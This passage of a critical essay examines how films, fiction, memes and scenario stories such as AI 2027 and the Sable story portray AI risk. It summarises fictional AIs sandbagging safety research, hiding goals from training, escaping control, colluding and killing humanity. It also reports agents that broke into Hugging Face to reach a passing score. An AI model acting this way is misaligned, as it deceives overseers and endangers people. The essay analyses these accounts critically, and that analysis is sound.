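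*Universal Paperclips* does nothing to support the fifth premise, that the AI could take over, which is the step sceptics doubt most. The player completes the takeover with one click, which releases the HypnoDrones. As Rhizome notes, the game's designer, Frank Lantz, never reveals how they work.

### The comet

Neither of Bostrom's parables includes companies, voters or journalists. A story about systemic risk needs more characters, and Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021) has a large cast. Two astronomers, Kate Dibiasky and Randall Mindy, discover that a comet will destroy life on Earth in about six months. McKay made the film as an allegory of climate change, and most of it is about why people do not act.

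The President decides to wait because of the midterm elections. When Mindy tells her that an impact is more than 99% certain, she decides to call it 70%. The astronomers go on a morning television show, where the hosts like to keep bad news light and the audience cares more about a pop star's love life. Dibiasky loses her temper on air and is mocked online. The government eventually launches a mission to deflect the comet, then turns it back because Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire and political donor, has learned that the comet contains valuable minerals. He plans to break it up and mine the pieces, but his plan fails when it is too late to try another.

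Each of these people responds to an ordinary incentive. The hosts want viewers, the President wants votes, and Isherwell wants minerals. The film comes closer to depicting systemic risk than the three computer films did. But McKay wrote a satire and made most of these people fools, so a viewer can easily conclude that the world needs a better president.

In a *Time* essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) called the film an even better parody of our response to AI than of our response to climate change. The month before, his Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In the essay, Tegmark rewrote common replies to warnings about superintelligence as remarks about an asteroid. The claim that human-level AI is impossible became "There is no asteroid". Stressing AI's benefits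 became "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", which is Isherwell's position in the film. Worry about China became "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first".

The device is funny, and some of the replies deserve the mockery. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark that looks worse after the Hugging Face incident. Tegmark is less inclined than McKay to blame foolishness. He believes the heads of AI companies have the best intentions but competition keeps them from slowing down, because "No player can pause alone."

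The comparison has serious faults, though. McKay's comet is certain to hit, and anyone with a telescope can check its path, so everyone who disagrees with the astronomers is in denial. For AI, Tegmark cites a survey in which half the researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He allows for this uncertainty by imagining astronomers who are equally unsure about an asteroid. But those astronomers could keep observing it until they knew, whereas no instrument measures the path of AI. The allegory portrays everyone who doubts the danger as being in denial, although some of them have thought about it and disagree.

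The comet also comes from outside. Nobody in the film built it or is trying to make it bigger, and people will die unless they act to stop it. Superintelligence, by contrast, will arrive only if people keep building it. Isherwell would be a closer match for the head of an AI company if he had made the comet himself and also warned people about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has described the worst case for AI as "lights-out for all of us".

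The astronomers in the film also have a workable plan, so a government that finally listened to Dibiasky would know which rocket to launch. Tegmark admits that researchers like him have so far failed to produce a plan they can trust for controlling a superintelligence, which is why he asks for more time. A government that took his advice would have to restrain its own companies and persuade its rivals to do the same.

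Finally, a comet has no goals, so it cannot illustrate why a superintelligence would kill us. To explain that, Tegmark switches to the West African black rhino. People drove it to extinction because they had other uses for its horns and habitat, not because they hated it. The example resembles Hawking's anthill but has the advantage of being a real event.

Tegmark reports that many of his scientific colleagues called *Don't Look Up* their favourite film and found it cathartic after years of being ignored. They did not need persuading. The film gives people who feel ignored an excellent way to describe their situation, whether or not their warnings are true.

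### Chiang's corporations

Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, thinks that technology start-ups already behave like the paperclip maximiser. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News, starts from Elon Musk's version of the parable, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. In Chiang's account, start-ups try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and achieve a monopoly, and they treat the damage as somebody else's problem. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

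Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve any problem but lacked insight, his word for the ability to step back and ask whether they were doing the right thing. Then he realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. We would normally expect governments to provide the restraint, but he thinks they have left the internet almost unregulated.

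Chiang thinks the parable reflects the people who repeat it. He argues that a superintelligence could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems that nobody else understands. In his view, people in Silicon Valley picture a ruthless competitor because that is what they know, and so they have created "a devil in their own image". He does not accuse anyone of using the parable to distract the public, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have the most to gain from doing so, is rather complacent about AI. But he does think that designing a friendly AI is more fun than regulating an industry, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon is the more urgent problem. The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* quotes a broader version of his argument from 2021: "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism".

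The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that corporations resemble superintelligences but denies that this is evidence against the danger. Both would be powerful optimisers that are not human, so we should expect them to have things in common. He notes that fusion power plants resemble stars, yet nobody concludes from this that such plants are impossible. He also points out that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that the billionaires took it up later.

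Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to have the insight to realise that a planet of strawberry fields isn't in its own interest. But if it cares only about strawberries, the fields are in its interest, and reflection would confirm this. Alexander uses Facebook to show that insight needn't change behaviour: its staff know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. The mathematician Chiang presents as harmless may also be dangerous. A commenter on Slate Star Codex argues that someone who cared only about theorems, and had the power, would turn other people's atoms into more brain matter.

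Another commenter there points out that Chiang's comparison works only if corporations do great harm by pursuing a narrow goal, and if they do, he has given a reason to fear any powerful system that pursues one. Corporations also differ from AI in ways that should make him more worried about AI. They consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go home. Bostrom would not count them as superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated and do many things worse than one person can.

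But Alexander is unfair to treat the essay as a bad argument about computers, since Chiang mostly wanted to write about companies. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises his separate argument that AI will not improve itself without limit. Chiang is also right about something that Bostrom's parable leaves out. In the 2003 version, "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes the fatal mistake, and they seem to have no employer, investors or deadline. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have since written about markets as monsters in their own right.

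### Metaphor and warning

Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, extends the objection from one parable to the whole genre. In her view, people who study films for hints about future AI have cause and effect the wrong way round, because writers start with a dramatic story about people and the plot then requires a humanlike robot or an all-powerful system. She reads Skynet and Colossus as expressing the helplessness of individuals against structures far above them, such as dictatorships, and Ava as standing for women whom men design and judge. She also cites a reading of HAL as a portrait of organisations that blame "human error" because they cannot admit their own flaws.

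She thinks literal readings do harm because they encourage what the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people who design, run and profit from an AI system. While the public argues about whether a robot might become conscious, governments and companies use software to score, monitor and nudge people, and poorly paid workers review violent images to moderate platforms. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) goes further and argues that the idea of AI as an existential risk comes from fiction.

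Hermann's complaint is about people who borrow film's images to explain science. She does not want film-makers to be more accurate, which would only make the stories poorer. One of her examples is *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), a short drama from *The Guardian* in which an actor plays a robot called Günther. The newspaper presented it as raising important questions about the ethics of AI. Her distinction is sensible, and her criticism applies to a good deal of campaigning. It applies less to the paperclip maximiser, which has no human face and no moment of awakening, and which Bostrom invented for a philosophy paper, not to serve a plot.

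Her claims that machines do not have intentions and that AI systems follow human interests have aged badly. OpenAI's agents may not have intentions in her sense, but they broke into Hugging Face when no human had an interest in their doing so. Her warning about blindness has held up much better. The website that retells the incident as a countdown of agents leaves out the people who switched off the safeguards, as she would have predicted.

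A story can be both a metaphor and a warning. Elephant in the Lab's *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* treats takeover stories as cautionary tales about AI that also stand for inhumane institutions. *Don't Look Up* shows why the two readings are compatible. McKay's comet stands for climate change, but a real comet could also hit us. What the comet represents and how likely an impact is are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Similarly, Chiang and Hermann may be right about why people tell stories of runaway machines, but we would still need evidence from outside the stories to know whether a machine could run away. If Bonta's account of the Hugging Face incident is correct, a company pursuing growth lost control of agents that were pursuing a passing score, and a film about the incident would have to portray both the company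 and the agents literally.

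## Cosmic horror: the shoggoth and the fear of an indifferent mind

Most screen monsters want something simple, and the characters survive by working out what it is. People who know that a vampire wants blood, for example, can bar the door or sharpen a stake. In cosmic horror, the threat is indifferent to people and beyond their understanding, so the characters cannot protect themselves this way. Even if they kill the creature, they still know how little they matter.

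The indifferent, incomprehensible monsters of cosmic horror suit the claim that an advanced AI might harm people as a side effect. The paperclip maximiser also illustrates that claim, but its goal is easy to understand and rather funny. A cosmic horror version would leave out the goal, and people would watch something take the Earth apart without ever learning why. That might convey how such an event would feel, but it would explain less about the cause. The argument about side effects depends only on indifference. A system could be easy to understand and still indifferent to us, or baffling and harmless, but readers who always see the two qualities in the same monster may think that one follows from the other.

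### The servants of the Old Ones

H. P. Lovecraft wrote *At the Mountains of Madness* in 1931, and a magazine published it in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of the Old Ones, a winged, star-headed species that built it long before humans existed. The explorers learn the species' history from carvings on the walls. The Old Ones bred shoggoths, shapeless masses of cells, to do their heavy work. The shoggoths grew whatever limbs and organs a task required, and the Old Ones controlled them by hypnotic suggestion.

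Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes the passages on what went wrong. The shoggoths develop a brain whose will "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it", and they begin to change shape without orders. The Old Ones fight a war to subdue them and win, then breed more. The new shoggoths are bigger and cleverer, carry out orders faster, and seem to talk to the Old Ones by mimicking their voices. AI companies should find this second round of breeding the most uncomfortable part of the story, because the Old Ones have already seen the danger and still want the labour.

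The full Substack version of *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* argues that Lovecraft gives the shoggoths no motive for their revolt, which makes it resemble a malfunction more than a rebellion. This is mostly right, although the narrator calls them "more and more sullen" (Standard Ebooks edition), and slaves have an obvious reason to resent their masters. This makes the shoggoths an imperfect example of indifference. Cthulhu would be a better one, but unlike the shoggoths, he was not created by anyone or put to work.

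In the story's best scene, two explorers in a tunnel hear a musical piping behind them and take it for an Old One, perhaps a wounded survivor. They feel a pang at leaving it behind. Then they look back, see a shoggoth, and remember that shoggoths can only imitate the voices of their masters, the Old Ones. The narrator compares it to a subway train rushing at people standing on the track. A train has no malice, so the comparison conveys indifference better than the headless bodies the explorers have just found. The piping is also relevant to chatbots, because the explorers could not tell from a familiar voice what was producing it.

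### The smiley mask

Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces the link between shoggoths and AI through 1,271 posts on Twitter, now X, and other online sources. The link began in 2015, when a Google program called DeepDream filled photographs with eyes and bits of animals, and a Reddit user asked whether it had made a shoggoth. The comparison was with the pictures until the end of December 2022, when it shifted to the AI itself, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Know Your Meme's entry of the same name, one Twitter user wrote that people could not accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and so had modified it "to be understandable". Another user, Tetraspace, replied with a crude drawing of two tentacled creatures. The first is labelled "GPT-3". The second, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", is the same creature with a small smiley mask.

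The bare creature represents a *base model*, which developers have trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. It can continue a nurse's advice, a racist rant or a murderer's confession, and it has no settled character. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. In February 2023 a user called anthrupad drew a more elaborate version with labels. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* explains that this version puts a small human face between the creature and the smiley. The face stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers.

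The shoggoth matches the engineering more closely than most allegories of AI do. Its huge body and tiny smile show that politeness is a late addition, which users can sometimes get around with a "jailbreak", a prompt that leads a model to ignore its rules. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used anthrupad's picture to explain the three stages of training in a series of posts viewed nearly 700,000 times.

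The meme's proportions are now out of date, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks, such as repairing a program, which changes what a model can do and what it pursues. Lambert, who teaches a course on such training, thinks the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models. The Hugging Face agents' pursuit of a passing score looks more like a fault of such training than a monster showing through it, though transcripts alone are not enough to tell.

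### Masks all the way down

A mask usually covers a face, so people who see the drawing may conclude that a chatbot is hiding a true self. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) recounts that after a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". But a model trained on human writing has learned from many stories about computers that want to be free, and Roose may simply have seen it produce another such character.

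Lambert sets out three possibilities. Training might conceal a stable agent, select one of many characters that the model can already play, or construct a character in a system that has no single self. The drawing suggests the first. Three months before the drawing appeared, a writer known as Janus had argued that a base model simulates characters and that none of them is the model. On the forum LessWrong, one user asked why there should be a real shoggoth when there might only be a pile of masks. Another had always assumed it was masks all the way down: "that's why it has all those eyes." The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that masks do not compute, so something underneath has to do the acting.

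Later research gives the second possibility the most support. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which pretraining teaches a model many "personas", and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers pushed models away from that persona by altering their internal activity as they answered, a technique called steering. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, to play human professionals, then asked whether it was a large language model. In one case the unaltered model answered that it was, but also that it was an engineer, while the steered model answered no. Steering also tended to give Llama a mystical persona. A mystic is a stock human character, so one mask had replaced another.

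In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained models on bad answers in one narrow field, such as insecure computer code, and the models began to give malicious answers in other fields. The researchers traced much of this to an internal pattern that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed the change. The models seem to have learned to act like villains from that pretraining text, though a viewer of the shoggoth meme would have said that the mask had slipped.

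Gwern's point still holds, because the network that produces the characters is not itself a character. Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The Assistant's account was wrong, but there was no sign of lying. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Farrell and Shalizi also warn, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, that some of a model's internal patterns may correspond to no human concept, which would limit what such work can explain.

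The drawing therefore captures how strange the machinery is, but the models that researchers have examined probably don't have a hidden personality. A future model could still acquire a stable goal that its Assistant persona does not reveal, and nobody can yet inspect a model thoroughly enough to rule this out.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the meme dehumanises models when it should stop people thinking of them in human terms at all. Calling a model a monster still places it on a scale of human qualities, at the bottom. By this reasoning a model "cannot be cold-hearted, just as atoms cannot be hot". The word "indifferent" therefore needs care, and should mean only that a system's goal takes no account of what happens to people. But people often use the image to counter a friendly product name. In the comments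 on the LessWrong copy of *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a member of Lightcone, the team that runs the forum, explains that its staff say "I asked shoggoth" to remind themselves that they neither understand nor trust the system. Murray Shanahan, the scientist who advised Garland on *Ex Machina*, would probably suggest that they use other metaphors too. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends moving freely between several.

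### Two interviews about something unknown

Garland's next film as a director, *Annihilation* (2018), is not about AI. Something from space strikes a lighthouse, and a shimmering zone spreads from it. The only soldier to return from the zone is the husband of a biologist called Lena, who then enters it with four other women. They find plants growing in the shape of people, and a physicist in the group works out that the zone refracts everything inside it, including DNA, as a prism refracts light. Her theory explains how the changes happen but doesn't identify any purpose behind them.

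A mutated bear kills one of the women. When it returns, it cries for help in her voice. This is Lovecraft's piping in the tunnel again, but here the audience cannot tell whether the bear is luring the others or whether the dead woman's voice has merged with its throat. In the lighthouse, a faceless figure copies Lena's movements. When she pushes against the door to get out, the figure pushes too and crushes her, so what feels like an attack may be only imitation. She escapes by leaving a grenade in its hands. Lena later tells all of this to a scientist, who asks what the figure wanted. She does not think it wanted anything, and she is not sure it knew she was there.

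"Plaything" (2025), an episode of *Black Mirror* about AI, takes place largely in an interview room, where police in 2034 question Cameron Walker about an old murder. As a games journalist in the 1990s, he received a copy of *Thronglets*, a program full of small yellow creatures that chirp and multiply. Its designer told him it was not a game, because the creatures were alive and the player had nothing to win. Cameron took LSD and believed he could understand the chirping. When an acquaintance tortured the creatures for fun, Cameron killed him. He then spent decades building the creatures better computers. In the interview room he draws a symbol and shows it to the camera, letting the creatures into the state's computer system. They broadcast a signal, and people collapse. Cameron has promised that this will free humanity from violence. He holds out a hand to the detective on the floor, and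 the episode ends without showing whether he was right.

Cameron speaks for the creatures throughout "Plaything", whereas nobody in *Annihilation* speaks for the thing in the lighthouse. He is lonely and devoted to the creatures, and he was on drugs when he first understood them, so viewers have to judge their intentions through an unreliable translator. This puts viewers closer than those of *Annihilation* to the position of people who rely on an AI's own explanation of what it is doing. The creatures' cuteness works like the shoggoth's smiley mask. But a man tortured them for fun, which makes self-defence a plausible motive, and Cameron attributes a kind one to them. *Annihilation* shows harm without a motive more clearly, although it leaves out the other half of the worry about AI, a system that works steadily toward a goal.

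### What to do about a shoggoth

If a threat is beyond all understanding, a frightened audience may see little point in studying it or writing rules for it. One of Lovecraft's two explorers, Danforth, panics so badly that he chants the names of Boston subway stations as he runs. The other, the narrator, writes his account to persuade a new expedition not to go. A commenter on LessWrong takes Lovecraft's general message to be that people should not meddle in what they do not understand. Cosmic horror therefore supports the case for not building the thing quite well, but it has little to offer an engineer who hopes to make it safer. Experiments, rather than the plot of a story, would have to show whether this kind of dread leads people to act or to give up.

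People who work on AI have often had a third reaction to the shoggoth, which is to grow fond of it. Goujon and Ricci found it on mugs, badges and soft toys, and think the publicity has partly tamed it. Lambert has a photograph of shoggoth stickers from a party at an AI conference in December 2025. The private joke can help colleagues remember how little they know, but this merchandise is unlikely to make anyone feel cosmic dread.

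### Farrell and Shalizi's older monsters

Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models are shoggoths but deny that this makes them new. Farrell (2023) argues this at greater length in *Shoggoths amongst us*. No one can hold all the knowledge a modern society needs, so people depend on vast systems that simplify it. A firm that makes car batteries does not need to know how lithium is mined, because the price gives it enough information. Officials sort millions of lives into categories, and opinion polls reduce a public to percentages. These systems make modern life possible, but they cannot care about anyone, and they look monstrous to someone who has lost a job or been put in the wrong category. A language model similarly condenses what people have written, so the horror behind the mask is human culture seen from an unfamiliar angle.

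On this view, the Singularity, the moment when inhuman intelligence transforms the world, came with the industrial revolution. Farrell thinks that enslaved programs will not rise up against us "any more (or any less)" than markets and bureaucracies already have. He argues that fantasies of revolt distract people from studying how markets and bureaucracies will interact with AI. He also notes that Lovecraft's horror grew partly out of racism and a hatred of democracy. Readers who notice that the shoggoths are slaves may not side with their owners.

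Farrell and Shalizi explain systemic risk better than the meme, which shows one monster and leaves out the competition between companies that worries Tegmark. Their comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies also makes it harder to treat AI as beyond human influence, since people have spent two centuries restraining those institutions through laws, unions and elections, with mixed results.

The best defense of the meme comes from a commenter on Language Log, who argues that people who fear AI imagine something that could continue without us, while markets, bureaucracies and democracies would all stop if humanity did. Another commenter replies that Farrell and Shalizi know of this possibility but think it is nonsense. Yet Shalizi's own summary, in Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), includes a similar distinction. He writes that the older monsters "actually run on human beings",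 whereas a language model consumes what human beings have produced. A market would cease to exist without its traders, which is a built-in limit that a sufficiently capable AI might lack.

That limit still applies to AI in practice. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on computers that people had built, powered and paid for. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The incident is some evidence against their view, because the agents chose their own targets. They could fairly reply that a bank run also produces a result that none of the depositors wanted. If so, they disagree with people who fear the shoggoth mostly about whether AI systems could one day do without the people who keep them running, and comparing AI to a market or a monster can't settle that question.

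## Stories written to argue the case: AI 2027, Sable and Writing Doom

A writer who wants to show that AI systems could do without people has to explain who would build the machines and keep the power on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario story published online in April 2025, gives a timeline for this. In its darker ending, AIs spend 2028 and 2029 directing people to build robot factories, and turn on humanity only once the robots can do nearly everything people did.

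*AI 2027* is meant as a story of roughly what could happen. So is the long story about an AI called Sable in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) won a contest for explaining superintelligence to the public. These stories can therefore fairly be judged as arguments.

### A forecast with characters

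Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel, which became AI 2027. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had replied to Ted Chiang, then rewrote their text in a livelier style.

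AI 2027 was written one period at a time through to an ending, then scrapped and rewritten from the start. The project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

The chapters of AI 2027 cover several months each in 2025 and 2026, then one month each in 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research. Readers feel the acceleration because more and more happens between one date and the next.

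The leading company, OpenBrain, is invented so that the story does not accuse a real one. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is also in the race. OpenBrain's AIs are numbered, and each has a role in the plot. Agent-1 is a good programmer, China steals Agent-2, Agent-3 flatters its makers and Agent-4 plots against them. The team admits that real developers update their models continually, but readers can follow five characters more easily than a stream of updates.

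The charts and figures in *AI 2027* make the story feel like a record of events, as the fake product launch did for *Slaughterbots*. In July 2027, for example, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, the story's imaginary AI company, while 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. Nobody can forecast a poll about an imaginary company that precisely, though readers can check the story's numbers against real events later.

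### From research assistant to ruler

The trouble starts when OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AIs that are good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research will get ahead of its competitors. By early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. China steals Agent-2 in February, which makes the US and Chinese governments less willing to slow down. Copies of Agent-2 then help invent Agent-3, which can program better than any human. By June, OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress every month, and its best researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of results.

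Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed, and its staff can barely follow the work. They had trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. They also trained it to be honest, but outside a few subjects they could not tell an honest answer from one that merely looked honest, so both earned the same reward. Agent-4 ends up with aims that nobody chose for it but that scored best in training, such as doing more research, gaining influence and not getting shut down.

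Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some of their safety research. Noise should make them worse, so the improvement suggests that they had been deliberately doing the research badly. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 already handles much of OpenBrain's daily business, including its security.

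In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to break out of its data centre. It has no reason to, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far less capable and far more reckless, and they exposed themselves for the sake of a test score. *AI 2027* makes a stronger case that people could lose control of AI by repeatedly giving it more responsibility.

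In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The reader then chooses an ending. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over officials by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal under cover of a peace treaty, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

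In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and questions them separately, and their answers contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds weaker models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a small committee controls the AIs and may or may not give up its power.

In AI 2027, two people changing their votes would turn one ending into the other. This is a good turning point, and it corrects the impression that the machines decide everything. But the happier ending also needs the safety research to go well, and the team calls its technical assumptions in that ending optimistic. A reader who remembers only the vote may conclude that caution is enough. The team does not recommend either path, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that they do not hope to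 create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Larsen has since argued for something slower than both. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for the world's major powers to agree to a verified slowdown, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

Much of the plot depends on a technical guess that, from Agent-3 onwards, the AIs will reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. The team concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". METR could read the reasoning of the Hugging Face agents in 2026, so in this respect reality had so far been better than the scenario. This was only partly reassuring, because METR read the reasoning after the attack.

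### Readers, critics and a report card

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, according to *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project blog post about its reception. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo when Skynet would be "fully operational". Less than a week later, Douthat published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview with the American vice president that also touched on AI. Vance reportedly read *AI 2027* and referred to its warnings when discussing international coordination, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *AI Futures Project*. This report is weaker evidence of influence than Reagan's question about *WarGames*.

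Critics' most obvious target was the timetable. It relies on METR's measurements of the longest programming tasks that AI can complete, with length expressed as the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If it kept doubling every four months, an AI that could do a one-hour task in March 2025 would manage a 64-hour task, or about eight working days, by March 2027, after six doublings. Reaching tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, would require five more doublings, or another twenty months. In *AI 2027*, AIs can already do tasks in March 2027 that would take a person years, because the team assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. That assumption may turn out to be right, but the published trend does not show it, and without it the story's events would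 happen much later.

The team has publicly corrected itself several times. In July 2025 it changed its model, which made the middle estimate a year and a half later. In December it replaced a graph because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly. It also added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for human-level AI, while its medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030. Few people who see a year in a title will think of this distinction.

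*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's blog post, makes the opposite forecast so that its writer can gloat at Christmas 2027. It predicts that by then nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. The Hugging Face incident has already made the first prediction difficult to defend.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes how the scenario has AI kill humanity, rather than its dates. It argues that a world with such powerful technology would also have far better defences against disease, yet the scenario gives the attacker advanced technology while its victims still rely on today's medicine. This is a good objection to stories in which one AI suddenly turns on a prepared world. In *AI 2027*, however, the same AI runs the factories, advises the governments and has no rival by 2030, so it would presumably run the defences too.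 The objection really applies to an earlier step in the scenario, when every powerful AI ends up on the same side.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) finds that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, Agent-4 appears 29 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 45 months, which moves it to the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because the later stages depend on how much AI speeds up research, and the team had misjudged the starting point. In a reply to a reader, the team explained that a METR study published after the scenario made its estimate of how much AI helped programmers in early 2025 look too high. AI companies' revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, as the team pointed out in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

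Few film-makers could score their stories against real events, as the AI 2027 team has done. But the team was scoring its own predictions, and the results cover only 2025, which the team had forecast largely by extending existing trends. Accurate forecasts for that year would be weak evidence of whether an AI like Agent-4 would deceive its makers, or succeed if it tried.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a stronger claim than *AI 2027* and puts less emphasis on dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes its three parts: the basic case that AI is dangerous, a story about how disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do. Most of the other chapters open with parables. In one, bird-like aliens feel strongly that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. The parable makes much the same point as Bostrom's paperclips, that an intelligent being's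 values can seem arbitrary to everyone else, but applies it to evolved creatures like us.

Sable is a new model from a company called Galvanic. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* places the story in the near future. Like Agent-3, Sable reasons in numbers instead of words. Galvanic sets it to work on a large collection of math problems, and while working on them it finds that its goals differ from the company's. It hides the difference so that further training will not remove it. Later it gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic in several waves. The weakened survivors depend more and more on AI, which eventually can operate without them.

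Unlike Agent-4, Sable escapes, and voters, generals and rival states play a much smaller part in its story. The story is therefore a poorer account of systemic risk, but it better shows how an AI without a body could get things done through people who do not know what they are working for, rather than by threatening them with missiles, as Colossus had to.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one example and say that nobody can know how the real events would go, but they do claim to know the ending. The usual comparison, which also appears in *AI 2027*, is with chess, where a beginner who faces a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison depends on both players having the same pieces. A beginner with enough extra pieces can beat a grandmaster, and an AI with no hands, money or power supply of its own starts with very few. The story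 has to show how Sable gets these resources, so its details matter more than the disclaimer suggests.

Several newspaper critics liked Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to an encyclopedia entry on the book, Anjana Ahuja found it "chillingly plausible", and Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, compared parts of it to a thriller and found its claims credible. *Book Review*, a long post on LessWrong, concludes that the thesis is probably true, but with less certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares.

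Lawfare's reviewer admired the prose but thought the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If weaker systems misbehave first, people may learn from them, and the Hugging Face incident could be one such case.

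Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are much harsher. Given the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they expected it to be full of evidence, but found "lengthy parables and analogies" and an entire part devoted to Sable. They complain that an extended metaphor is hard to answer because its premises are never stated in a testable form. They are right that the Sable story is not evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they did not offer it as evidence, and that it answers people who cannot imagine how a computer program could hurt anyone. But a reader may be convinced by the story and believe they were convinced by the argument. A careful author would want to keep the two separate, which is difficult in a book that opens chapter after chapter with a parable.

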